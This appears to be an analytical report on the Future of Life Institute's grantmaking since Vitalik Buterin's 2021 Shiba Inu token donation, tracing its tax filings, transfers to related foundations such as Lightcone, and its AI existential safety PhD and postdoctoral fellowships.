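# The Future of Life Institute's grantmaking since its 2021 endowment

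## The institute, its first grants and the 2021 gift

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US charity that works on large-scale dangers from powerful technologies, mainly artificial intelligence and to a lesser degree nuclear weapons and biotechnology. According to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*, five people founded it in March 2014: physicists Max Tegmark (its president) and Anthony Aguirre, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, and psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. Its headquarters are in Campbell, California. Outside the field, people mostly know FLI for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI research. It also lobbies governments and gives grants to researchers and other organisations.

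Until 2021 FLI had little money of its own. It spent $468,809 in 2020 and held $2.4 million in assets, according to InfluenceWatch's online profile of the charity, *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens that FLI values at $665.8 million, about 1,400 times its 2020 spending. Most of what follows covers what FLI has funded since then and how much of that an outsider can check.

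### The grants of 2015 and 2018

FLI's grantmaking began with a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where 79 people discussed the problems that advanced AI might cause. Elon Musk then announced a donation of $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The call for proposals went out the same month and offered about $6 million in two sizes of grant, according to the page for the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would fund a small group of researchers for up to three years, and centre grants of $500,000 to $2 million would set up a research centre on AI policy. Work that only made AI more capable did not qualify. FLI promised confidential review by outside experts, on the model of the US science agencies. It estimated that about half the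 money would go to computer science and a fifth to policy, with the rest split between education and a combined category of law, ethics and economics.

FLI received about 300 applications requesting some $100 million in total. Sixteen reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter of the applicants to write full proposals (Tegmark, 2015, *AI grant results*). On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight.

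FLI's annual report put the total for the 37 grants at $7.1 million, and the programme's page now gives $6.5 million, but the individual awards listed in the report add up to $6.70 million. Of that, $4.76 million went to 32 project grants. The largest of these gave Stuart Russell at Berkeley $342,727 to study how a machine could infer what people want from their behaviour, given that people often pursue their own wishes badly. Percy Liang at Stanford worked on systems that detect when conditions differ from those they were trained for. Other projects were far from computer science. Peter Asaro at The New School studied who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, and Michael Webb at Stanford studied tax policy in an automating economy. Four grants totalling $449,000 paid for workshops, a summit on the future of work and a summer programme for gifted school pupils. The one centre grant,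 $1.5 million to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy, made up 22% of the $6.70 million.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is the one outside assessment of the round, though Open Philanthropy was not a disinterested party. A much larger funder that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, it had added $1.186 million to Musk's money and had an adviser on the review panel (Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic). FLI staff also read the assessment before it was published. Open Philanthropy's staff picked out four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow and nine more that Open Philanthropy might have been willing to fund itself. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community who, the staff thought, would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway.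 The staff had also become more worried about proposals that used the vocabulary of AI safety to describe work the researchers were already doing. They held most of these judgments with low confidence because they had not looked at the projects in depth.

Open Philanthropy was also surprised by how little many projects cost. The three-year projects averaged around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student. FLI had decided to lower the average grant to fund more projects, and ten of the 32 project grants were below the call's $100,000 minimum. Some applicants complained about the lower average at the time. Open Philanthropy repeated FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. One of the papers, from Russell's group, introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine and a person play a game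 towards the person's goal, which only the person knows.

For the 2015 round, the annual report's count of 37 grants is better than the 34 in *Grantmaking work*, the Future of Life Institute's current index of its programmes. The programme's page has no summary for three of the awards in the annual report: André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon ($200,000, on verifying AI that controls physical machinery), Heather Roff of the University of Denver ($136,918, on autonomous weapons) and Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova ($275,000, on ethical principles in collective decisions). FLI gives no reason. It seems unlikely that the grants fell through, at least for Platzer and Rossi, because the same page credits both with publications and talks under the programme, and its introduction still refers to 37 researchers. The three names are also consecutive in the annual report's alphabetical list,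 so most likely somebody dropped a block of entries when moving the list to a new website.

The second round was smaller and narrower. In July 2018 FLI gave $2 million, again from Musk, to ten projects on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the awards, which ranged from $78,289 to $276,000. Although this round had the most technical theme, it included some governance research. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, received one of the two largest awards for a programme on AI governance, and The Anh Han at Teesside University modelled what would make competing developers keep to a safety agreement. The other of the two largest awards went to Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University for a mathematical study of how to control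 a universal AI.

The two rounds did not use quite all of Musk's donation. When FLI announced the 2015 winners in *$11M AI safety research program launched*, it planned to keep about $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising. The 2018 grants used half of that, and neither award list accounts for the other half.

### How the 2021 gift came about

The tokens that changed FLI's finances began as a way to publicize a new cryptocurrency. In August 2020 an anonymous developer under the name Ryoshi created Shiba Inu, a "memecoin", or cryptocurrency whose appeal comes from a joke and its following (here, a joke about a breed of dog). Ryoshi said that he had given half of all the coins to Buterin, who had not asked for them. According to Fortune (2021), Ryoshi reasoned that the coin would grow and survive as long as Buterin did not sell. *Vitalik's $1B SHIB Accident* (Noda, 2026)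 and other later accounts date the transfer to May 2021, but the earlier date looks right, because Fortune's report is from that same month and traces the story to Ryoshi's own founding document.

In the spring of 2021 memecoin prices rose sharply, and the tokens Buterin had been sent unsolicited passed $1 billion in value on paper. He gave one large part to CryptoRelief, a fund for COVID-19 relief in India, and another to FLI, which by Noda's account got roughly half. The gifts pushed prices down. Fortune reported that Shiba Inu fell 33% after the donation to India, which took nearly $4 billion off the coin's total value.

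That fall is a good reason to be careful with any single figure for what FLI received. A quoted price holds for the small amounts that change hands on an ordinary day. Someone who tries to sell a large share of all the coins in existence pushes the price down while selling, and may run out of buyers altogether. Buterin expected exactly this. He has said he thought FLI would manage to sell only $10–25 million worth, and that it in fact realised roughly $500 million. (He told the story in March 2026, while distancing himself from FLI over its turn to policy advocacy.)

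FLI's own figure is higher. Its spokesperson, Ben Cumming, told Brendan Bordelon that the value of the gift "ultimately came to $665.8 million" (Bordelon, 2024, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*). FLI had earlier declared €603 million in a 2023 filing to the European Union's transparency register. The two figures are about the same at $1.10 to the euro, a normal rate for that year.

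The accounts suggest how $665.8 million and $500 million can both be roughly right. FLI's total revenue for 2021 was $549.5 million, according to InfluenceWatch, which is $116 million less than the stated value of the gift alone. Revenue in a US charity's return includes gains and losses on the sale of assets, so a gap of this kind would appear if FLI booked the tokens at their price on the day they arrived and then sold them for less. This is an inference, since the published summaries do not break the revenue down, but it fits with the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, which show net assets of $537.1 million at the start of 2022. *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* (2026), an article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, has FLI and CryptoRelief converting nearly $500 million between them. The $500 million must be FLI's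 alone, because FLI could not otherwise have ended 2021 with $537 million.

The terms of the gift left Buterin with no formal say over what FLI funded. The Future of Life Institute describes it as a "large and unconditional donation" that serves partly as an endowment. Strictly, an endowment is money that a donor has told a charity to keep invested, spending only the returns or a fixed share. FLI's accounts for 2022 and 2023 show no such money, since they class all of its net assets as free of donor restrictions. A newer finances page on FLI's site uses the more exact phrase "funds functioning as an endowment", an accounting term for money that a board has chosen to invest for the long term but could choose to spend.

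Before the gift, the institute had run almost entirely on unpaid work. In 2015, directors and volunteers ran it, and it spent nothing on fundraising and almost nothing on administration. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes 2021, the year of the gift, as the start of a move from a "largely volunteer-run organization" to an international one.

### The programme of June 2021

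On 3 June 2021, within weeks of the gift, the Future of Life Institute announced a multi-year grant programme of $25 million and thanked Buterin and the Shiba Inu community for it. The programme came to less than 4% of the gift. The announcement did not include the size of the gift or any plans for the rest of the money.

Its purpose was to reduce existential risk, which FLI defined as the risk of events that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. FLI set out four aims. The first was to reduce such risk directly, for example by making sure that increasingly powerful AI stays aligned with humanity's interests. The second was to work against things that wreck cooperation between countries, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, an arms race in autonomous weapons, and nationalism fed by biased media. The third was to support institutions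 and activities that improve cooperation. The fourth was to develop shared, hopeful visions of the long-term future that would give countries a reason to cooperate.

These aims are broader than a research programme. Three of the four concern relations between people and states, and technical AI research is one example under the other. But the spending FLI proposed leaned heavily towards research and training. "Shiba Inu Grants" would support projects in "research, education or other beneficial activities". "Vitalik Buterin Fellowships" would bring new people into the field, with tentative plans ranging from summer programmes for school pupils to three-year postdoctoral posts in AI safety. Academic grants and fellowships would be in computer science, behavioural science, and policy and governance. The announcement does not mention lobbying or public campaigns, though "other beneficial activities"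 could include them.

### How a US charity gives money away

FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it is exempt from income tax and its donors can deduct what they give. It may fund other charities and do a limited amount of lobbying; Cumming told Bordelon that FLI's ceiling is $1 million a year. The simplest way for it to give is a direct grant, paid from its own account to a university or another charity. Most tax-exempt organisations must file a yearly return, Form 990, whose Schedule I lists the US organisations that received grants. ProPublica, a US news organisation, republishes these returns in a searchable database.

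Grants made by other routes are harder to trace. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor no longer owns the money paid in but may recommend grants, which the host charity normally makes. The host lists these grants on its Form 990 among all its others and need not say who recommended them. FLI ran its 2015 programme through such a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which is probably why its award list gives amounts "recommended" rather than amounts paid. FLI has also moved most of the 2021 gift into a donor-advised fund and other nonprofit bodies.

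Some of those bodies may be related organisations, which are separate legal entities that share directors with a charity or are controlled by it. Each files its own return, so a reader who wants a full account has to find every return and avoid counting transfers between them as outside grants.

The name on a grant list can also be misleading. A project with no charitable status of its own often receives money through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts the grant on the project's behalf and usually keeps a small fee. Seth Baum's 2015 grant for modelling the paths to superintelligent AI, for example, is listed under Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs, a charity that sponsors many small projects and has no particular connection with AI.

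How a grant starts also affects what outsiders can learn about it. In a call for proposals, a funder publishes a theme, rules and a deadline, and anyone eligible can apply, so outsiders can compare the awards with the published call. FLI accepts no unsolicited requests, so any grant outside its calls, contests and fellowships is an invited grant, one that FLI decided on itself, and there may be no public document from before the decision. FLI also pays partner organisations for work on its own projects, such as films about autonomous weapons, and calls these arrangements collaborations.

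Many invited grants in this field are for general support, which means the recipient can spend the money on any of its work. FLI has received such grants too, including $100,000 from Open Philanthropy. These grants are hard to sort by subject, because an organisation that does research, briefs politicians and campaigns in public can spend the money on any of the three.

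## What the accounts show about where the money went

FLI's net assets fell from $537.1 million at the end of 2021 to $11.6 million a year later. Grants account for most of the fall. About half of the grant money went to two new organisations run by FLI's directors, and the public databases name no recipient for nearly all of the rest.

### From $537.1 million to $11.6 million

The losses began before 2022. FLI reported $665.9 million of non-cash donations and a $123.6 million loss on sales of assets in its return for 2021, according to Intellispect, a database of nonprofit tax returns. The loss confirms that FLI sold tokens for less than they were worth when it received them. At the end of 2021, it held $78.0 million in cash and short-term savings, $335.0 million in investments and $123.9 million in "other assets", which were probably unsold cryptocurrency.

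The Future of Life Institute's statements for 2022, which anyone can read in the German parliament's lobby register, contain every step of the rest (amounts rounded):

| Step in 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | $537.1 million |
| Dividends, interest and donations | + $4.4 million |
| Grants to charitable organisations | − $372.7 million |
| FLI's own programmes | − $5.1 million |
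| Management and general costs | − $1.2 million |
| Investment losses | − $150.8 million |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $11.6 million |

Donations made up only $21,898 of the year's income. The investment losses were much larger than everything FLI spent on its own work. According to tax figures on ProPublica, about $90.0 million of the losses came from selling assets at a loss. The remaining $60.8 million or so came from falls in the price of assets that FLI did not sell. FLI had only $11.4 million of investments left in December, so most of the $60.8 million must have come from assets that lost value before FLI gave them away during the year.

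The losses over the two years came to $274 million, or 41% of the $665.8 million at which FLI values the gift. That left roughly $390 million for grants and running costs, so the gift's stated value is well above what FLI ever had available to give.

### Who received the $372.7 million

Schedule I of the 2022 return is the natural place to look for the recipients. Kindora, a search tool for fundraisers, lists 24 FLI grants from several years' returns but misdates them all, labeling the three from 2021 as 2024 and the later ones as 2025. It also puts FLI's annual giving at $207.1 million, which is the sum of three years' grants.

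A second database makes it possible to put the years right. Grantable counts three grants in 2021, five in 2022, four in 2023 and twelve in 2024. Intellispect names the three from 2021, and Grantable's 2024 list together with Kindora's amounts identifies the twelve from 2024. That leaves nine. Grantable also has FLI's giving falling by 29.7% between 2023 and 2024, so the four grants of 2023 must add up to about $8.94 million, and only one combination of four does. The other five belong to 2022:

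- $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation
- $25,025,000 to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation
- $2,950,000 to the Improve the News Foundation
- $1,113,685 to the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance, for a conservation platform called Wise Ancestors
- $161,865 to the Good Ventures Foundation, for an AI fellowship programme

The two large transfers also appear in the recipients' returns for 2022, so their date is certain. The dates of the three smaller ones are inferred from the arithmetic. Kindora lists a $10 million grant to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation alongside them, but that grant was made in 2021.

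The five add up to $191.8 million. The databases list no recipient for the remaining $180.9 million, which is 49% of what FLI granted that year and more than four times what it has visibly given to outside organisations since the gift.

A recipient could be missing for innocent reasons. Charities report foreign grants on a separate schedule by region, without names, and the databases may also have lost an entry. Grantable's chart of yearly giving peaks at $79 million, which is the total of the five 2022 grants if one counts only cash and excludes the securities that Lightcone received. A database built that way could omit a grant made entirely in securities or tokens. The missing grant could also be a large payment into a donor-advised fund. FLI moved most of the gift into such a fund and other nonprofit bodies, and the named transfers are too small to make up most of it. But this destination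 is a guess. The original filing is public and should show at least whether the recipient was American.

### The Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation

Lightcone (unrelated to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong) was formed in Nevada in 2022. Its first tax return, as republished on the nonprofit data site Siviq, lists no employees and four board members: Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. All four are also directors of FLI, whose only other director is Viktoriya Krakovna.

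Lightcone received $112.6 million of its $162.6 million as publicly traded securities. It earned $0.8 million, lost $5.6 million on paper and made one grant of $10 million to a donor-advised fund it had set up at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It ended the year with $147.7 million, nearly all in listed securities, with smaller holdings in hedge funds and private companies.

Lightcone is legally a supporting organisation, a charity that exists to support another named charity, in this case the Future of Life Foundation. FLI itself has no stated claim on Lightcone's money.

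The Future of Life Foundation, which starts new organisations, also dates from 2022. According to Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*, the foundation received $25,025,000, earned $10,877 on it and spent nothing that year. Aguirre was its president and Chita-Tegmark its treasurer.

FLI recorded $187.6 million of charitable grants to these two bodies in 2022, and by December the only money to have left either of them was the $10 million that Lightcone put into a donor-advised fund. This is not improper, since a charity may move its savings into separate legal entities, and the accounting rules treat a transfer to another charity as a grant. But a reader who takes "$372.7 million in grants" to mean funding for research projects will be badly misled.

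### Yearly spending, and how much of it left the group

The amounts for 2023 and 2024 come from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*, and those for 2025 come from its *Financial Statements*. Management costs make up the difference between the columns and the totals, except in 2021, when the available breakdown does not separate them from programme spending.

| Year | Grants | Known part to related organisations | Other programmes | Total expenses |
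|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.5 million | none | $2.5 million, with management | $16.1 million |
| 2022 | $372.7 million | $187.6 million | $5.1 million | $379.0 million |
| 2023 | $9.2 million | $6.5 million | $6.1 million | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | $7.3 million | $0.2 million | $8.6 million | $17.4 million |
| 2025 | $26.7 million | none disclosed | $17.6 million | $46.2 million |

The 2023 row is the most likely to mislead, because $6.5 million of the $9.2 million in grants was a further transfer to Lightcone, which sent $4.25 million back the same year. At most $2.7 million went to anyone else. In 2024 the only related recipient was Wise Ancestors ($169,000), whose board includes FLI's executive director, so about $7.1 million went to unrelated recipients.

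The split for 2025 is less certain because the audited statements give a total without naming recipients. US accounting rules require charities to disclose material dealings with related parties. FLI's note covers money received from Lightcone, costs shared with sister organisations and payments to board members, but lists no grants to a related body. Most or all of the $26.7 million therefore probably went to outsiders. If so, FLI's giving to outsiders grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025, while its total grants tripled.

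The accounts do not yet show who received the most in 2025. ProPublica's listing ends with the 2024 return, and a US charity can extend its deadline for the 2025 return to mid-November 2026. Kindora's list of "2025" grants does not help, because FLI made none of them in that year.

Over the five years, FLI recorded $429.4 million in grants. Related organisations received at least $194.3 million, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation received the $10 million granted in 2021, and $180.9 million has no named recipient. That leaves about $44 million, a tenth of the total, for other named recipients, and more than half of it dates from 2025.

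"Everyone else" includes the Improve the News Foundation, whose status as an outsider is debatable. Tegmark started the news-comparison service it runs, but FLI's auditors do not list the foundation among the related organisations. FLI gave it $8.3 million between 2021 and 2023. Excluding that sum, the $10 million and the $180.9 million, FLI's direct grants to outsiders over those three years total about $2.1 million.

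Lightcone has also made its own grants. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists nine later ones worth $46.0 million, again dated to impossible years. Two of them, $4.25 million and $21.05 million to FLI, match the donated investments in FLI's 2023 and 2024 accounts to the dollar, so the list most likely covers those two years. The other seven total $10.75 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $8.0 million to Improve the News, $1.9 million to the Beneficial AI Foundation (which FLI's 2025 accounts treat as related) and $40,000 to the Civil Liberties Foundation.

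If that dating is right, Lightcone paid $18.8 million to organisations outside the group in 2023 and 2024, nearly twice the $9.8 million that FLI paid. FLI's accounts would then have shown only about a third of the two organisations' combined giving to outsiders. The jump in 2025 would also be harder to interpret, because some of it could be money that Lightcone would previously have granted directly and now routes through FLI. Only Lightcone's 2025 return could show how much.

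### In what sense the gift is an endowment

FLI is now funded almost entirely by transfers from Lightcone. In 2025 it received $45,234,659 in contributions, with $45,197,838 from Lightcone and $36,821 from all other sources. In 2024 Lightcone gave $21.05 million and other sources gave $86,620, which is consistent with the $85,000 from "individual and new donors" listed on FLI's *Finances* page. *Finances* says the rest of that year's spending was "covered out of our endowment".

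FLI's accounts show little money labelled as an endowment. FLI had no donor-restricted money at the end of any year from 2021 to 2025, and it does not have much of a board-designated endowment either. Its net assets at the end of 2025 were $4.3 million, about five weeks of spending at that year's rate.

Lightcone holds the invested money, but in 2022 it too answered "no" on its return when asked whether it held donor-restricted or board-designated endowment funds. Yet it classed its whole $147.7 million as subject to donor restrictions. The restriction probably concerns purpose (the money has to serve the mission of the Future of Life Foundation) and does not require anyone to preserve the capital.

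FLI's "endowment" is in practice a pool of investments held by a separate charity with nearly the same board, which sends FLI roughly what it needs each year. This gives FLI the independence people usually want from an endowment, because it can plan without raising money and no outside donor can threaten to withdraw. But the arrangement depends on what a few directors who sit on both boards decide, and the accounts contain no rule about how much they may spend.

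They do not seem to be trying to make the money last forever. Kindora lists Lightcone's assets as $174.4 million, probably from its 2024 return. The $45.2 million that went to FLI in 2025 would be 26% of that, while a university endowment typically pays out 4% or 5% a year. At 26% a year, the assets would run down within several years unless investment gains or new money replenished them.

Investment gains seem to have replaced much of the money given away so far. After 2022 Lightcone gave away $46.0 million and received $6.5 million from FLI, yet its assets rose by $26.7 million, which implies about $66 million from investment returns or other sources. US shares rose strongly in both 2023 and 2024, so returns could explain all of it, but some could also have been transferred from another part of the group.

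### Why the award pages and the accounts do not match

FLI's website lists awards by programme, with a name and an amount for each. The total of these awards can't be compared directly with the total grants in the accounts, because the two measure different things.

The awards on FLI's website don't match the grants in the accounts mainly because of donor-advised funds. If FLI pays $10 million into such a fund, it immediately records a $10 million grant to the host charity. If the host later gives $500,000 of that to a university on FLI's recommendation, FLI records no new grant. The award can therefore appear on FLI's website in one year, while the matching expense is recorded in FLI's accounts, or Lightcone's, for an earlier year under the host's name. Adding the website's awards to the grants in the accounts would count the same money twice.

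The 2015 programme, which also ran through such a fund, awarded $6.7 million, but FLI's total expenses that year were only $1.7 million, according to ProPublica. Part of the difference is because the awards were paid over several years, but FLI's expenses also had to cover everything else it did.

Something similar probably happened with the $25 million programme of June 2021. The programme centred on academic grants and fellowships, but FLI named no university among its US recipients for 2021 or 2022. In 2021 FLI also gave $103,000 to individuals in the US and $50,000 abroad, far too little to fund a programme of that size. The most likely source of the early awards is the $10 million that FLI paid to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2021, and Lightcone's $10 million of 2022 is a second possible source. But FLI gave the purpose of its own payment only as "charitable work in support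 of FLI's mission", so nobody can match an award to it from FLI's return.

Some grants that FLI pays from its own account also reach the recipient through an intermediary. In 2024 it gave the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $2.47 million for Encode, Tarbell, The Elders, the Collective Intelligence Project and university research on nuclear war. Schedule I gives only one amount for all five. FLI sent another $619,861 for research on nuclear war through CAF America, a charity that passes donations on to organisations abroad. The return names the purpose of both grants, which it does not do for money in a donor-advised fund.

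A smaller difference comes from timing. FLI records the full expense of an unconditional grant once it has promised the money, usually when it notifies the recipient. If a grant has conditions, FLI records the expense only as the recipient meets them. An award page may list the full value of a five-year award at the start, while FLI records the expense year by year. At the end of 2025, FLI owed only $43,000 in promised but unpaid grants, so any longer commitments it had made must have been conditional or another fund's responsibility.

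Some direct grants have no published recipient. The twelve US grants of 2024 add up to $6.3 million, about $1.0 million less than the audited total for the year. The gap for 2023 is $0.3 million. Payments to individuals and foreign organisations could easily account for these gaps, which are small compared with the $180.9 million of 2022.

### The 49% on FLI's website

FLI's finances page lists grants to other organisations as 49% of its 2024 spending, while the audited accounts show $7.26 million out of $17.40 million, or 42%. The page's figures are labelled approximate and unaudited, but the difference has a more specific cause.

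The audited accounts list $1.19 million of "contracts and awards" in 2024 separately from grants, and the auditors count it under FLI's other programmes. Adding it to the grants gives $8.45 million, or 48.6% of spending. The page's other categories (personnel, professional fees, media, travel and office costs) all match the audited lines to the nearest percentage point, so the page must count the $1.19 million as grants.

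FLI did the same thing a year earlier. Its first statement for 2023 put grants at $9.86 million, and the audited statement put them at $9.20 million. The difference, $657,759, is within a dollar of the audited figure for contracts and awards, $657,760.

The better percentage depends on what the line contains, and the accounts have no description of it. It could plausibly include contest prizes and payments to partners on FLI's own projects. A prize is a way of giving money away, so the website's broader category is defensible, but "grants to other organisations" is the wrong name for it if some of the money went to individuals or bought services. The audited 42% is safer for comparing years because the auditors used the same categories in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

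### The growth of FLI's own programmes

FLI's spending on programmes other than grants rose from $6.1 million in 2023 to $8.6 million in 2024 and $17.6 million in 2025. These are costs of work that FLI does itself or pays others to do for it. The largest lines, including the smaller part of each that belongs to management, moved as follows:

| Type of cost | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
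| Marketing and communications | $1.0 million | $1.9 million | $5.8 million |
| Payroll | $2.6 million | $3.6 million | $5.0 million |
| Legal and professional | $1.9 million | $2.0 million | $4.4 million |
| Contracts and awards | $0.7 million | $1.2 million | $2.0 million |
| Travel and events | $0.5 million | $0.9 million | $1.7 million |

Spending on marketing grew sixfold in two years and overtook payroll as the largest cost after grants. It accounts for 44% of the growth in spending on FLI's own programmes between 2024 and 2025. Payroll grew much more slowly, so FLI expanded mostly through purchases from outside firms, such as advertising and professional services, and less through hiring. The accounts' categories are too broad to show what the purchases were for. "Marketing and communications" could cover an advertisement for a fellowship as well as a campaign for a law, and a lobbying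 firm's fees could be recorded under "legal and professional".

Grants to outsiders grew even faster than spending on FLI's own programmes. In 2023 FLI spent more than twice as much on its own programmes as it gave to outsiders, and in 2024 it spent somewhat more ($8.6 million against $7.1 million). In 2025 outsiders received more, with up to $26.7 million against $17.6 million for FLI's own programmes.

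## PhD and postdoctoral fellowships

FLI has chosen 26 fellows since the 2021 gift. Of these, 17 PhD students and four postdocs work on technical AI safety, and five PhD students study US-China relations on AI. The technical fellowships are named after Vitalik Buterin and are part of the $25 million programme of June 2021. FLI opened them in September 2021, according to the *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley research group that later hosted the first postdoctoral fellow.

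### What counts as AI existential safety research

The technical fellowships fund only research on "AI existential safety", which FLI defines in *Technical PhD Fellowships*. The definition covers analysis of how AI would most probably cause an existential catastrophe and which kinds of research could make that less likely. It also covers technical work that could, if it succeeded, help reduce the risk to extremely low levels. FLI's examples include ways to predict how a system will behave in situations unlike its training, objectives that give a system no reason to deceive its overseers or amass resources, and protection of advanced AI against cyberattack.

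Two kinds of work do not automatically qualify under FLI's criteria: preventing smaller harms, such as collisions between self-driving cars or unfair predictions of who will reoffend, and making AI systems more competent in general. FLI calls the first valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. Either can still qualify as part of "a coherent plan" for applying the results to existential risk.

Under that exception, whether a project qualifies depends as much on the applicant's argument as on the topic. Open Philanthropy's worry about relabelled research in the 2015 round applies here too. FLI's main protection is to require applicants to argue their case in writing and their advisers to support it.

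### Eligibility, selection and terms

At first the PhD fellowship was open only to people who would start a PhD in 2022. Within weeks FLI opened it to existing students who had no other funding for this kind of research. The rules then changed little. *FLI AI Safety Grants*, a copy of the last call on the grant-search site Granted AI, lists the full conditions. Every adviser must confirm to FLI that they will support the student's work on AI existential safety, although first-year students need only one willing professor. A student who changes adviser needs a new confirmation. Current students must explain how the fellowship would let them continue such research or switch to it. Fellows can study in any country. Each summer they send FLI a progress report of about one page.

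Applicants submit a research statement of up to three pages and name up to three referees. FLI interviews shortlisted applicants and makes its offers by the end of March. For the first class, 25 outside academics chose eight PhD students and one postdoctoral researcher from almost 100 applications, according to *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). About one applicant in eleven was chosen, a slightly lower rate than in 2015.

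A PhD fellow receives tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension. The fellowship also provides a stipend of $40,000 a year in the US, UK or Canada, and $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. Postdoctoral fellows receive $80,000 a year and the same $10,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships* adds that the postdoctoral funding lasts three years, subject to yearly renewal, and that FLI adjusts both stipends to local conditions outside those three countries. Postdoctoral applicants need a written promise of support from a mentor at the host institution. Neither stipend has risen since 2021, so inflation has reduced the value of both.

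Two details that affect the cost are unclear. In Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, the yearly funding covers "tuition, fees, and the stipend of the student's PhD program up to $40,000", but the limit could apply to the stipend alone or to the whole package. CHAI's notice lists the $10,000 for research as a yearly sum, while FLI's current wording could mean a single payment.

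### The fellows

| Class | Technical PhD | Postdoctoral | US-China PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Anwar (Cambridge), Casper (MIT), Chen (ETH Zurich), Jenner, Jones, Pan and Treutlein (Berkeley), Jin (Max Planck Institute) | Stiennon (Berkeley) | |
| 2023 | Oesterheld (Carnegie Mellon), Yin (Berkeley) | Park (MIT) | |
| 2024 | Bailey (Stanford), Sharma (Oxford) | Lubana (no university given), Schoots (Oxford) | |
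| 2025 | Jain (Berkeley), Moore (Stanford) | none listed | Blomquist (Oxford), Ferguson (Cambridge), Wang (Southern Denmark) |
| 2026 | Duan and Thiergart (Oxford), Zhang (Washington) | none listed | Galeev (Johns Hopkins), Loke (King's College London) |

Almost half of the technical PhD fellows belong to the first class. Later classes had two or three each. FLI lists no postdoctoral fellow after 2024, although it held another round with a deadline in January 2026. It doesn't explain the drop or say how many people applied in the later rounds, so the cause could be weaker applicants, a higher bar or a smaller budget. Six of the 17 PhD fellows went to Berkeley, twice as many as to any other university.

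Most of the 2022 class worked on topics within ordinary machine learning. Several fellows studied robustness, a system's ability to keep behaving well when its inputs are unusual or someone is trying to trick it. Stephen Casper combined robustness with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Johannes Treutlein studied how a model can learn a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. Usman Anwar worked on penalties for causing side effects, and on how a machine could infer from people's behaviour which limits they observe. Nisan Stiennon, the postdoctoral researcher, worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. Zhijing Jin's topic, language technology for social good, was the furthest from FLI's definition.

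### What the fellowships cost, and who paid

FLI does not publish a cost per fellow. Over five years, the stipend totals $200,000 and the research funding totals between $10,000 and $50,000, but tuition varies too much between universities to calculate a single overall figure.

Payments for five of the 2022 fellows allow a better estimate. Anwar, Chen, Jenner, Jin and Treutlein also held Open Philanthropy fellowships, and the two funders split the cost equally, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. FLI's share probably includes its 2022 grant of $161,865 to the Good Ventures Foundation, which belongs to Open Philanthropy's main donors. The Beneficial AI Foundation, FLI's partner in running the technical fellowships, has paid Good Ventures another $314,200, according to Impala, a database of charitable giving. That sum almost certainly covers 2023 and 2024, because the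 Beneficial AI Foundation's grants from those two years match the total of all its grants listed on Impala. GrantExec's *Beneficial Ai Foundation* puts them at $394,185 in 2023, and Impala puts them at about $360,300 in 2024.

If the whole $476,000 was FLI's half of five fellowships for three years, one fellowship costs about $63,000 a year, or $317,000 over five years. Open Philanthropy's forecast of $1.84 million for eleven fellows, five of them at half cost, works out to less, about $216,000 per full fellowship. But one of the eleven was already in the fifth year of his PhD and can't have needed five more years of funding. For its 2019 to 2021 classes, Open Philanthropy expected to pay between $230,000 and $291,000 per fellow.

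The table applies both figures to all of FLI's fellows. It assumes that everyone stays for the full term, that US-China fellows cost as much as technical ones, and that FLI pays half the cost of the five shared fellows, which is why the number of fellows is 14.5.

| Fellowship | Number at full cost | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical PhD | 14.5 | $216,000–$317,000 | $3.1–4.6 million |
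| US-China PhD | 5 | $216,000–$317,000 | $1.1–1.6 million |
| Postdoctoral | 4 | $250,000–$270,000 | $1.0–1.1 million |
| All | | | $5.2–7.3 million |

The total is about 1% of the stated value of the gift and much less than FLI's grants in 2025 alone. On the same assumptions, FLI and its partner had paid roughly $3 million by the summer of 2026, which is probably less than half of the total. The newest fellows will need funding until 2031.

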